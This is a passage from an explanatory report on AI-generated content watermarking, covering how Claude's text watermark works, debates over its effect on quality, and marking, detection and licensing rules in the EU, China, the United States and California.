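Critics objected most strongly to companies letting anything other than quality influence their models' choice of words. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. He says the watermark makes the model prefer words from a green list, which will sometimes not include the best word. He concludes that the text must get worse, and that the only question is by how much. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* likewise accuses AI companies of treating words as interchangeable.

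Gruber's description fits schemes that raise the probability of green tokens. The watermark in Claude belongs to a different family. A language model already chooses among plausible words at random, according to their probabilities, and these schemes change only where the random numbers come from. In Aaronson's version, the secret key and the preceding words give each candidate word *i* a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the word, the program picks the word with the highest value of

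*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ)

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key produces 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". The formula gives 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41 for "grey", so the program picks "grey". With other preceding words, the key would produce other numbers, and over many such choices the program would still pick "overcast" 60% of the time, matching the model's original probability.

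To check a text, the detector uses the key to recalculate each word's number. It does not need the user's question or the model's probabilities. In text written without the key, the numbers average 0.5. In watermarked text they tend to be higher, because words with high numbers are chosen more often. For a word with probability *p*, the average is 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.71 for "grey". If only one word is possible, *p* is 1 and the average is 0.5, so that word contributes no evidence. This is why the watermark is faint in factual passages and in text that Claude has only proofread. SynthID-Text uses a tournament between candidate words instead of this formula, but Anthropic says its version also changes only the source of the randomness.

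Aaronson therefore rejects the claim that a watermark must lower quality, as does the blogger Mowshowitz. In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026), Gruber conceded that random choice improves a model's prose and hoped that the watermark did no harm, but he still believed that randomness serving another purpose would make the text slightly worse.

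In the main test in real use, Google DeepMind compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports that its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it has given no figures.

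Gruber replies that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are too crude a measure, because nobody rejects an answer for saying "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. The criticism is fair, because the ratings rule out a large loss of quality across ordinary conversations but could miss a small one that only a careful reader of literary prose would notice. Gruber has not shown how such a loss would arise when the probabilities stay the same, but one possible cause is repetition. The same key and preceding words always produce the same numbers, so a recurring phrase could push the model towards the same continuation each time. A developer can avoid this by leaving repeated phrases unmarked, which makes detection slightly harder. On the evidence so far, a noticeable loss of quality in Claude's text seems unlikely.

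That conclusion does not extend to every text watermark, because the code does not prescribe a scheme and a company could choose one that favours green tokens. Even then, the loss of quality need not be serious. Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) compared text watermarks on quality, the length of text needed for detection and resistance to tampering. They judged the techniques of the time, including a well-known green-list scheme, good enough to deploy. According to Uuk, Bontcheva told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, though both were defending a code they had helped to write.

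Daring Fireball quotes stronger objections from the software developer James Padolsey, who expects the watermark to cast suspicion on people who use AI for harmless help while failing to catch determined cheats. Aaronson accepts that determined cheats will escape detection. A user can remove the mark by translating the text into French and back, having an open model paraphrase it, or asking Claude to put an emoji between words and then deleting the emojis. Under the code, watermarks should survive paraphrasing and repeated translation, but only as far as technically feasible, which excuses many failures in text watermarks.

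### Compliance and enforcement so far

Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. The study appeared more than a year before the first deadline, so it shows how much companies still had to do, not how many later broke the law. Such audits can also miss watermarks for which outsiders have no decoder. The free detectors that signatories must now provide should make a repeat of the study more accurate.

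Companies' descriptions suggest that implementation remains uneven. In August 2026, OpenAI mainly marked images and audio rather than text, according to Axios. Anthropic marks text broadly, but for image files it describes only signed metadata, while the code normally requires a watermark as well. Its free checker reads that metadata. The detector for its text watermark is in private preview, open to the kinds of organisation the code lists and to some business customers with duties of their own. Anthropic does not state how often the detector misses Claude's text or wrongly flags human writing. The code requires companies to measure such errors and give authorities their documentation on request, but does not clearly require them to publish the figures.

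National enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI office started work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the Polish digital ministry and calls the office the first fully established national AI enforcer in the EU. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and fine them. The report mentions no cases. According to the report, common EU standards for marks and detectors are still in preparation, so for now the office would have to judge a company's watermark largely by the company's own tests.

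## Permission to release: detectors, registration and state licensing

Under the EU's marking duty, a company can launch an image app without first showing that its marks work. An authority may ask for test results later, when the app's pictures are already circulating. A government could instead require this proof before allowing the product on the market. China already requires many generative services to register, and its assessors check labelling during registration. In the United States, senators have proposed licences for powerful models, though mainly for reasons other than labelling.

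### A working detector as a condition of release

In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (2023), Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed requiring developers to demonstrate a reliable detector before releasing a generative model to the public. After release, anyone would be able to use the detector for free to check whether a text or picture came wholly or partly from that model. The group included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

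While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Knott and colleagues thought its planned chatbot notices and deepfake disclosures would not be enough for people who came across unlabelled AI content elsewhere. A teacher marking an essay needs to know how much of the work the student did, and a content moderator needs to know whether a thousand similar posts come from one campaign. Knott and colleagues compare this with food labels, which the law requires where buyers have a specific need for the information, even though buyers have no general right to know everything about their food.

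As generators get better at imitating human work, forensic detectors have less evidence to work with. Reliable detection therefore requires measures on the generating side. The developer would carry the duty because only the developer can build these in.

The law would let each developer choose a method, such as using a watermark, looking for statistical features of its model's text, or keeping a private log of everything the model generates. A detector with a log would check text against it, like a plagiarism checker. Knott and colleagues thought logging deserved more attention, partly because it seemed to resist paraphrasing better than watermarks did. However, it can't cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

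They also say the tool would give users a probability that the model wrote a short text, with a margin of uncertainty, and might give no answer for a very short one. In a longer document, it could point to particular passages. A document with a few scattered AI suggestions would count as human, and one full of them as AI-generated. A further tool, which a company, a non-profit or an international regulator could run, would query the detectors of the most popular models and combine their answers.

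Knott and colleagues do not say which authority would judge a developer's demonstration, or whether the rule should cover models already in use. They would leave acceptable error rates to the interpretation of the law, where officials can change them as technology and attacks develop. They do insist that developers test a detector on human and AI content that was not in its training data.

### Evasion, small developers and open models

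Knott and colleagues accept that people will try to evade any detector, for example by running text through paraphrasing software. They would require a detector to be reliable "in the current adversarial context", so a developer would have to show that it withstands the attacks known at the time. This is a fair standard at release, but new attacks will follow, and the proposal sets no schedule for retesting the detector.

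To address cost, they suggest that small developers could build on open-source detectors, governments could pay for research, and advertising could bring in some revenue. They also exempt companies that adapt someone else's model only through prompts, assuming that the original developer's detector will still recognise the output. That is reasonable for prompts, but not for fine-tuning, which badly weakened the text watermarks that Scharff and colleagues tested. If the law also exempted companies that fine-tune models, a model could pass the test at release and then lose most of its watermark the first time a company fine-tuned it.

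Developers of open-weight models would have to comply too. Knott and colleagues point out that most open models are derived from a small number of well-known ones. If those came with working detectors and licences requiring anyone who modified them to stay compliant, many of the models derived from them might comply as well. Developers could also make the marking code harder to find and remove. The authorities would notice an open model with many users in any case, but they might not notice one used by a small group, such as a state-sponsored propaganda team. The proposal relies on ordinary police work to deal with such groups.

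Knott and colleagues saw some influence of their idea in the European Parliament's 2023 recital about making clear that content came from AI, but they wanted a binding article that required a workable detector. The final Act requires output to be detectable but does not require proof in advance. Unlike the Act, their proposal did not separate models from systems. A footnote in the paper explains that "foundation models" means systems that use them.

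### Why the EU's test before launch is not a licence

Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the proposal, later became a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the provider section of the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code contains a weaker version of the proposal. Signatories must test their marks and detectors under realistic conditions before putting a system on the market, and regularly afterwards.

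Unlike under a licensing system, nobody outside the company has to see the test results before launch. For now, the company chooses its own benchmarks and decides whether its detector is good enough. It may invite independent experts, or run the tests under a regulator's supervision in a "regulatory sandbox", but it doesn't have to. An authority that wants the documentation must make a reasoned request for it. A company that has not signed the code does not have to follow the code's testing procedure.

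So the app company in the beach example could start selling its app even if it had tested the watermark badly. An authority could act only after finding the problem.

### How registration works in China

China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in 2023, set up a system that is officially a filing procedure but works much like a licence. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include many public chatbots and image generators. The process has roughly five steps:

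1. **Preparing the tests.** The provider builds a library of at least 10,000 risky keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.
2. **Assessing the service.** Assessors check the training data, the model's output and the provider's safety measures against a national standard.
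3. **Filing or registration.** The provider applies through the local office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A service with its own model needs a filing with the national regulator. An app that directly calls a model already on file needs only local registration.
4. **Displaying the result.** The app must show which filed or registered service it uses, with the model's name and its number, in a prominent place or on its product page.
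5. **Repeating the assessment.** The provider assesses the service again after important updates to the model.

Providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registrations for 955 apps and features by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Four months earlier, the figures were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations grew faster than filings, which suggests that more companies are building on models that have already completed filing.

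The tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Unlike the EU code, it gives sample sizes and pass marks.

| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
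| Records of where self-collected data came from | 1,000 items | All have records |
| Self-collected data that others had barred from collection | 100 items | None |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
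| Labels on generated content | Not specified | Comply with national rules |

Providers must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Output is "acceptable" if it is free of 31 listed risks. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power and also includes discrimination, copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and serious inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medical advice. It does not include the risk that people will mistake AI output for human work.

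The numerical tests therefore do little to help detect AI-generated content. For photographers, the check on barred data goes further than the EU's training summary, because assessors look at individual items. This helps to enforce opt-outs but does not help anyone recognise AI output.

Labelling is a separate item in the assessment of the model's output. Assessors check whether labels on images, videos and other content comply with China's labelling rules, which also apply after release. A service has to pass every item in this part of the assessment, so missing labels alone would make it fail. The regulator can therefore require labels before the public sees any output. But the standard does not specify how many outputs to inspect, how often a label may be missing, or whether labels must survive cropping and compression. It also does not require a public detector.

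The pass marks are also less strict in law than they look, because the standard is only recommended and its assessment methods are in an appendix marked "for reference". The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models there.

Part of the system covers models that run outside the provider's own computers. In September and October 2026, three services that run on phones completed filings. The standard requires such services to be activated through an official channel on first use, to review output with a safety module on the device, and to update whenever the phone is online. A provider could use the same arrangement to keep a marking tool up to date, but it would not work for weights that people download and run with software they choose.

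### Licensing proposals in the United States

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency would also be able to withdraw licences and enforce safety standards. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* calls the proposal the centrepiece of his testimony. Altman also suggested labelling, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

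Four months later Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, and the Republican Josh Hawley published a one-page plan, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The plan would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing their data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

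Under the heading of transparency, the framework also calls for providers of AI systems to watermark deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. The senators did not make this a condition of the licence, so a developer could have received a licence for a model without showing that anyone could detect its output. The plan places the licensing duty on those who develop models and the watermarking duty on those who provide systems, a division much like the one the AI Act later made. The watermarking duty would have covered only deepfakes, so an ordinary AI-written essay would not have needed a watermark.

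OpenAI's enthusiasm for licensing then faded. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

Proposals in Congress became more ambitious again in 2026, but they mainly addressed catastrophic harm. In July, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu sponsored a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary might gain the power to ask developers to prove they were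 taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to go further. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and more examination of those models before deployment. Their letter does not mention watermarks or labels.

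These powers also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under a licensing rule the model stays off the market, while under a power to block or shut down models it goes on sale or stays in use. This matters for marking because a missing watermark is easy to overlook. An official with a blocking power would have to notice that the watermark was missing and then argue that this made the model unsafe, whereas under Knott and colleagues' rule the developer would have to provide a working detector.

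### What a check before release can and cannot achieve

The best reason to check a model before release is that nobody can recall published weights. That check is the last chance to ensure that every copy starts out with the best available mark and that a detector for it exists.

A regulator also has more leverage before a launch than after it. The small app company risks only a limited fine for unmarked pictures, and only if an authority finds them and pursues the case. If the company needed a working mark before it could launch, it would have a strong reason to get the mark right, and it would bear the cost of proving that the mark works, rather than the authority.

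Large companies could comply with such a rule more easily, because running thousands of tests, writing the documentation and waiting for an answer would cost a start-up a much larger share of its budget than it would cost OpenAI. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have spared most small developers by covering only sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses. That limit may be sensible for safety tests, but it leaves out models that matter for detection, since even a small image generator can make a convincing picture of a beach. Knott and colleagues suggested using realism as the criterion instead, which would cover such models but bring many more small developers into the system.

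In China, 133 services completed filings in two months, so a government can process a large number of them. The figures do not include how many applicants failed or gave up, or how long they waited, so they are not enough to determine whether the system favours large firms.

A check at release also depends on the developer asking for permission. Someone who leaks a model's weights will not apply for a licence, and a developer abroad may publish a model without seeking approval in the user's country. A government can keep an unapproved service out of app stores or block its website, but it is much harder to stop people sharing a file of weights. People who want unmarked output would have a reason to use unapproved models, so licensing would not remove the need for forensic detection.

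A model that passes the release test may not stay detectable. The Chinese standard and the EU code both require repeated tests, which deal with the developer's own updates. But nobody can require everyone who fine-tunes or merges open weights to retest the model, so the release test would have to cover such changes.

### Choosing a pass mark

A regulator that can refuse a release needs to know when to refuse. CSET makes a similar point about licensing in general when it discusses Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, saying that the government must first define the key elements of licensing. A detector error rate that sounds strict may be good enough in one setting but not in another.

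Suppose a developer's detector finds 95% of AI-generated texts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. A regulator tests it on two collections of 10,000 texts, one with 5% AI-generated texts and one with 50%.

| | 5% AI-generated | 50% AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts correctly flagged | 475 of 500 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 95 of 9,500 | 50 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 16.7% | 1.0% |
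| AI texts among those not flagged | 25 of 9,430 (0.3%) | 250 of 5,200 (4.8%) |

Both columns describe the same detector, but the share of its results that are wrong depends on how common AI text is. Where AI text is rare, one flag in six falls on human writing, so a university could not punish students on the basis of a flag. Where half the texts are AI-generated, only about one flag in a hundred is wrong, but nearly one in twenty of the texts that pass as human is AI-generated, which might be too many for an editor who wanted to publish only human writing.

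In general, if *p* is the share of texts that are AI-generated, *t* the share of these that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

To cut the share of wrong flags to 1% in the first collection, the developer would have to reduce *f* from 1% to about 0.05%, or one human text in 2,000. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but only by missing more AI texts. A pass mark therefore has to specify at least the two error rates and the text length, and it should reflect how people will use the result.

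Testing each detector separately would still not be enough. Under Knott and colleagues' proposal each developer supplies a detector for its own model, and most people would use a tool that queries many of them. Suppose ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags a given human text is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

All ten detectors would have passed a test with a 1% limit on false positives, yet the combined tool would wrongly flag almost one human text in ten. To keep the combined rate below 1%, each detector's rate would have to be about 0.1%, and the limit would have to tighten as more models came onto the market.

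## Model licences, open-source release and model hosts

A test before release covers the model as its developer built it. The developer can attach conditions to the licence to influence what happens to the weights afterwards. In the beach example, the licence could require the fine-tuner to keep the marking code and to put the same requirement into its own licence, so that the app company has to keep the code too.

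A contract binds only those who accept it. If the fine-tuner leaves the clause out of its own licence, the app company may never learn of it. The developer can end the licence or sue over a breach, but a viewer deceived by the beach picture generally cannot, and no authority checks compliance. Breaches are also hard to notice, because an unmarked picture lacks the mark that would have traced it to the model.

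### What real licences require

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) are the best-known attempt to pass on conditions in this way. They let people use, change and share a model but ban a list of uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same bans. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff et al.) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted such licences by the end of 2023.

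Few of the bans concern the recognition of AI output, as these examples show.

| Licence | Example | Terms on disclosing AI output |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience RAIL | BLOOM, a language model from 2022 | Users must make clear that text they spread is machine-generated |
| CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | No general duty to disclose; bans false information meant to harm others |
| Llama 3 Community License | Meta's Llama 3, 2024 | Users may not present output as human-made |
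| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025 | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image and video model Wan 2.1, 2025 | None |

BLOOM's licence goes further than the EU's labelling duty, which covers text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest. But the licence requires a statement that people can read, and none of the five licences requires anyone to keep a machine-readable mark.

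Software projects that use a model sometimes also drop its licence conditions. Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from models on Hugging Face to software projects on GitHub in their 2025 study *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In 35.5% of the cases where a project used a model, the project dropped restrictive clauses by adopting a more permissive licence. The study covered restrictions in general, so it does not show how often projects drop disclosure clauses, but it suggests that a model's developer cannot count on the next user's licence to repeat the original terms.

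There is little public evidence that developers have gone to court over such clauses. They have little reason to, since a missing label doesn't harm them and a lawsuit might put off other users.

### California moves the duty out of the contract

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires a "latent disclosure" in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text. This marking gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. Under the original wording, which AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) reproduces, a company that licensed its system to others had to require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add this marking. If the company learned that a licensee had removed the ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, according to Jones Day's *California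 Enacts AI Transparency Law Requiring Disclosures for AI Content* (2024).

These rules applied for less than two months. AB 853, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), postponed their start from January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September the state enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately and replaced the rules. The table compares the two versions, using the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026).

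| | Before SB 1000 | Since 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to mark output | Providers of systems with over a million monthly visitors or users | Providers of any publicly accessible system, whatever its size |
| When a provider grants a licence | The contract must require the licensee to keep the marking ability | The provider must tell the licensee about its duties under the act |
| When the provider learns of a breach | It must revoke the licence within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, it must end the licensee's permission or send a notice |
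| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system once the provider has revoked the licence | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using and offering it, and report back |
| If the licensee does not comply | Officials can seek a court order and legal costs | The provider must report it to the Attorney General; a penalty of $5,000 per violation applies |

The duty to revoke was a poor fit for open-source licences. Apache 2.0, for example, grants copyright permission irrevocably, so a developer that had released a model under it could hardly withdraw that permission from someone who deleted the marking code. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the June version of SB 1000, says the new wording is meant to be compatible with common licensing practices.

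The June version still made marking a term of the licence. TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that this left developers to police their customers, and asked for duties that applied directly to licensees. The final version partly does this by giving a licensee that receives a notice a duty under the act itself, even if its licence lets it change the model however it likes. A developer can therefore keep a permissive licence and still start a process that ends with the Attorney General.

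A week can pass before the fine-tuner has to change anything. If a developer discovers on a Monday morning that the fine-tuner has removed the marking code, the developer has until Thursday morning to send a notice, and the fine-tuner then has until the following Monday to comply. SB 1000 sets no deadline for the developer's report to the Attorney General.

It starts only if the developer knows about the breach and can identify the licensee. SB 1000 expressly does not require developers to monitor or investigate licensees. This is understandable for open-weight models, which thousands of people may download without giving a name, but it also means that a developer that does not check on its licensees has nothing to report.

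Removing the user threshold may lead to more marking than the new notices do. Under the old rule, a fine-tuner with a few thousand users had no marking duty of its own. The duty now applies to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible generative system, which probably includes a fine-tuner who publishes a modified image model. Officials can pursue that fine-tuner without waiting for the original developer to complain.

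### Federal attempts to override state law

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court, but did not itself repeal any of them. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) described California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016. California expanded its AI Transparency Act nine months after the order.

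Congress has more power to override state law. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a draft that two House members, one from each party, released in June. The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Lawyers could disagree about how much of California's act that phrase would cover. The state could say that marking concerns a system's output, while a developer could reply that it has to build the marking in during development.

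The dispute was still going on in late November. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt to erase state AI laws since the order, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can do so (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). For now, developers have to plan for California's rules as they stand.

### Open-source systems and bare models in the EU

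Article 2(12) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from much of the Act, but not from Article 50. The European Commission confirms in paragraph 23 of its guidelines that providers of open-source systems have the same transparency duties as other providers. A volunteer who packages the beach model with a simple interface and offers the program for free still has to make sure that its pictures carry marks and that people can detect them as AI-generated.

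A developer that publishes only the weights has no such duty. Under paragraph 24, open-source models, data and tools count as components and fall outside Article 50, unless they amount to an AI system "in part or in whole".

This gives a developer a reason to leave out the interface, since it has to supply marks and a detector only if it includes one. A user can still install a free interface from elsewhere in a few minutes. Paragraph 24 contains no test for cases in between, such as weights published with a short script that generates a picture.

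A fine-tuner's obligations also depend on what it starts from. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a company modifies an existing generative system with new training data and puts it into service under its own name. The company becomes the provider of a new system and must mark that system's output, whereas a fine-tuner who uploads only weights does not have to.

### The ban on removing marks, and its exception

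Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* promise to prohibit others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata markings. They can put this prohibition in their terms and conditions, acceptable use policy or documentation. It makes exceptions for legitimate purposes, including security audits and research. For open-source systems and models, signatories only have to tell users in the documentation that leaving the markings intact is good practice.

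The clause covers only metadata, so the prohibition need not mention watermarks. It also protects only markings already on content, whereas California's original licence term protected the system's ability to add them. A customer who strips the metadata from a finished picture therefore breaks the prohibition, but a fine-tuner who deletes the marking code arguably does not, because the pictures made afterwards never had metadata to remove.

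The code also states that signatories cannot guarantee compliance with the ban further down the chain, and it does not hold them responsible for others' compliance. Signatories make a separate, stronger commitment not to offer or promote tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks.

The code also exempts signatories from its rules on protecting signing keys where a program runs on the user's own computer and protection is impossible. This matters for open-source programs, whose users could extract the key and sign whatever they liked.

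### Would a licence that protects marks still be open source?

The exception for open-source releases avoids a conflict over what "open source" means. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition, requires a licence to allow modified versions and not to exclude any field of use. It also rules out terms that depend on a particular technology, so a clause requiring one company's watermark would also fail on that ground. Its separate definition for AI, published in 2024, includes the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". Removing a watermark changes the output, so a licence that forbids it restricts that freedom. RAIL licences fall outside the definition because they ban certain uses.

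The EU has its own test for whether a general-purpose model counts as open source. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* summarises, the licence must permit use, access, modification and redistribution. A model does not qualify if its developer limits it to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution or restricts use according to the number of users. This excludes FLUX.1 [dev], a popular image model with a non-commercial licence, and Llama 3, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. The developer also may not charge for the model and must publish its weights, architecture and usage information, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

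None of the restrictions in that summary concerns marks. A developer could argue that requiring people to keep marking code is like requiring them to credit the original author, which the AI Act allows in an open-source licence. The opposing argument is that a marking clause, unlike a credit requirement, limits how people can change a program's behaviour. Neither the code of practice nor the guidelines on Article 50 settle the point.

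Losing open-source status would have fairly small legal consequences for a developer. It would have to write documentation for authorities and for companies that build on its model. It has to publish a training summary and follow a copyright policy with or without that status, and Article 50 applies to open and closed systems alike. Open-source status makes even less difference for models with systemic risk, because their developers face additional duties whatever the licence, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The app company might benefit if the developer lost its exemption, since the company would then be entitled to information about the model.

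An unusual licence clause could deter commercial users. Many companies approve software for internal use by checking its licence against a list, and a lawyer may need to review a model with an unusual clause. A developer that wants its model to be widely used therefore has good reason to choose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence.

A marking clause would probably also add little in the EU. The app company must mark its pictures whatever its licence requires. The clause would create a new duty only for people who don't already have one, such as the fine-tuner and hobbyists at home, and they are the people the developer is least likely to find or sue. California's approach seems better suited to open models because it places the duty in the law and leaves the licence unchanged.

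### What model hosts have to do

A model host can reach people whom the original developer cannot identify. Hugging Face and Civitai, which specialises in image models, have accounts for uploaders and can remove a file for everyone at once.

From 1 January 2027, California's AB 853 will prohibit a host from knowingly making available a generative system that does not place the required disclosures. The rule has no minimum size, applies whether or not the host charges, and covers downloads by California residents, so a host in another state or country can fall under it. SB 1000 left the prohibition unchanged but greatly increased its likely reach. Previously, the section on disclosures bound only providers with more than a million monthly users, so a host could argue that smaller models did not count, an argument that is now much weaker.

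The word "knowingly" limits the rule, because the California Legislature did not require hosts to test models, and a host that runs no tests may know very little. A complaint with sample pictures, or a copy of a developer's notice to its licensee, would presumably be enough to establish that the host knew. A careful host could generate a few pictures with each new image model and check them for a marking, but it would then risk liability for any failure it found and did not act on.

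The act has other drafting gaps. It defines a "GenAI hosting platform", but the prohibition applies to a "GenAI *system* hosting platform", which it does not define. A court would probably treat the two as the same. The penalty is also harder to calculate for hosts than for providers and large online platforms, which commit a new $5,000 violation each day they break the act. The daily rule omits hosts, so a court would have to decide whether a host that offers one unmarked model for a month has committed a single violation or one for every download.

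Fine-tuners often publish an adapter rather than a complete model, so many hosted files can't generate anything alone. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes the images a base model generates. The base model and the program the user runs determine whether those images carry a mark. The act does not make clear whether an adapter is a generative system that a host must refuse.

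Model hosts' existing rules can be difficult to enforce. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute analysed the metadata of models on Hugging Face and Civitai and found almost 35,000 made to depict identifiable people. Most were on Civitai, and together they had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% targeted women. Many listings indicated that the model was meant for making non-consensual sexual imagery, which the hosts' terms of service prohibited.

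The study also reports that fine-tuning a model to depict a person takes only about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The study's count is based on metadata, so it misses models with uninformative descriptions, and the study did not examine whether the models marked their output. But if thousands of models remained online while openly breaking a rule, a host is unlikely to notice a missing watermark, which nobody can see from a description.

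Outside pressure can quickly change what a model host allows. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025 after its payment processors objected. Two months later, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find for a while, but one host could not remove them from circulation on its own.

The EU's AI Act does not require model hosts to check for marks. Its obligations for distributors concern high-risk systems, and the European Commission discusses hosting services only as places that spread content. The Digital Services Act lets anyone notify a host of illegal material, but a missing mark does not by itself make a set of weights illegal. The rules may differ for a host that also lets visitors generate pictures in the browser.

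### One image model in the EU and in California

Suppose the developer in the beach example trained its image model with 2 × 10²³ computing operations and published the weights under Apache 2.0, with separate marking code. The fine-tuner used another 10¹⁹ operations to adapt the model to resort photography, dropped the marking code and uploaded the new weights to a host. The app company sells its app in the EU and California. By January 2027, each of them will have the following duties.

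| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish a training summary and follow a copyright policy; no duty to mark | Include disclosures in pictures as far as technically feasible, offer a free verification tool, notify licensees of their duties |
| Fine-tuner | None under Article 50 | Probably the same as the developer; also fix or withdraw the model within 96 hours of a notice |
| Model host | None to look for marks | Do not knowingly offer a model that fails to place disclosures |
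| App company | Mark every picture and supply a detector | Probably include disclosures and offer a free verification tool |

The first column for the developer and fine-tuner depends on how much computing each used. The European Commission considers an image model general-purpose if it turns text into images and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The developer's model is above that threshold, but with a somewhat smaller model the developer would have had no duty to publish a training summary either. As CADE explains, a fine-tuner may become the provider of a new general-purpose model if modifying the model takes more than a third of the original computing. Here, a third would be about 6.7 × 10²² operations, and the fine-tuner used less than a six-thousandth of that.

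California's act does not separate models from systems in this way. It refers to the "model weights" of a generative system, which suggests that publishing weights alone can make the developer a provider with a duty to mark.

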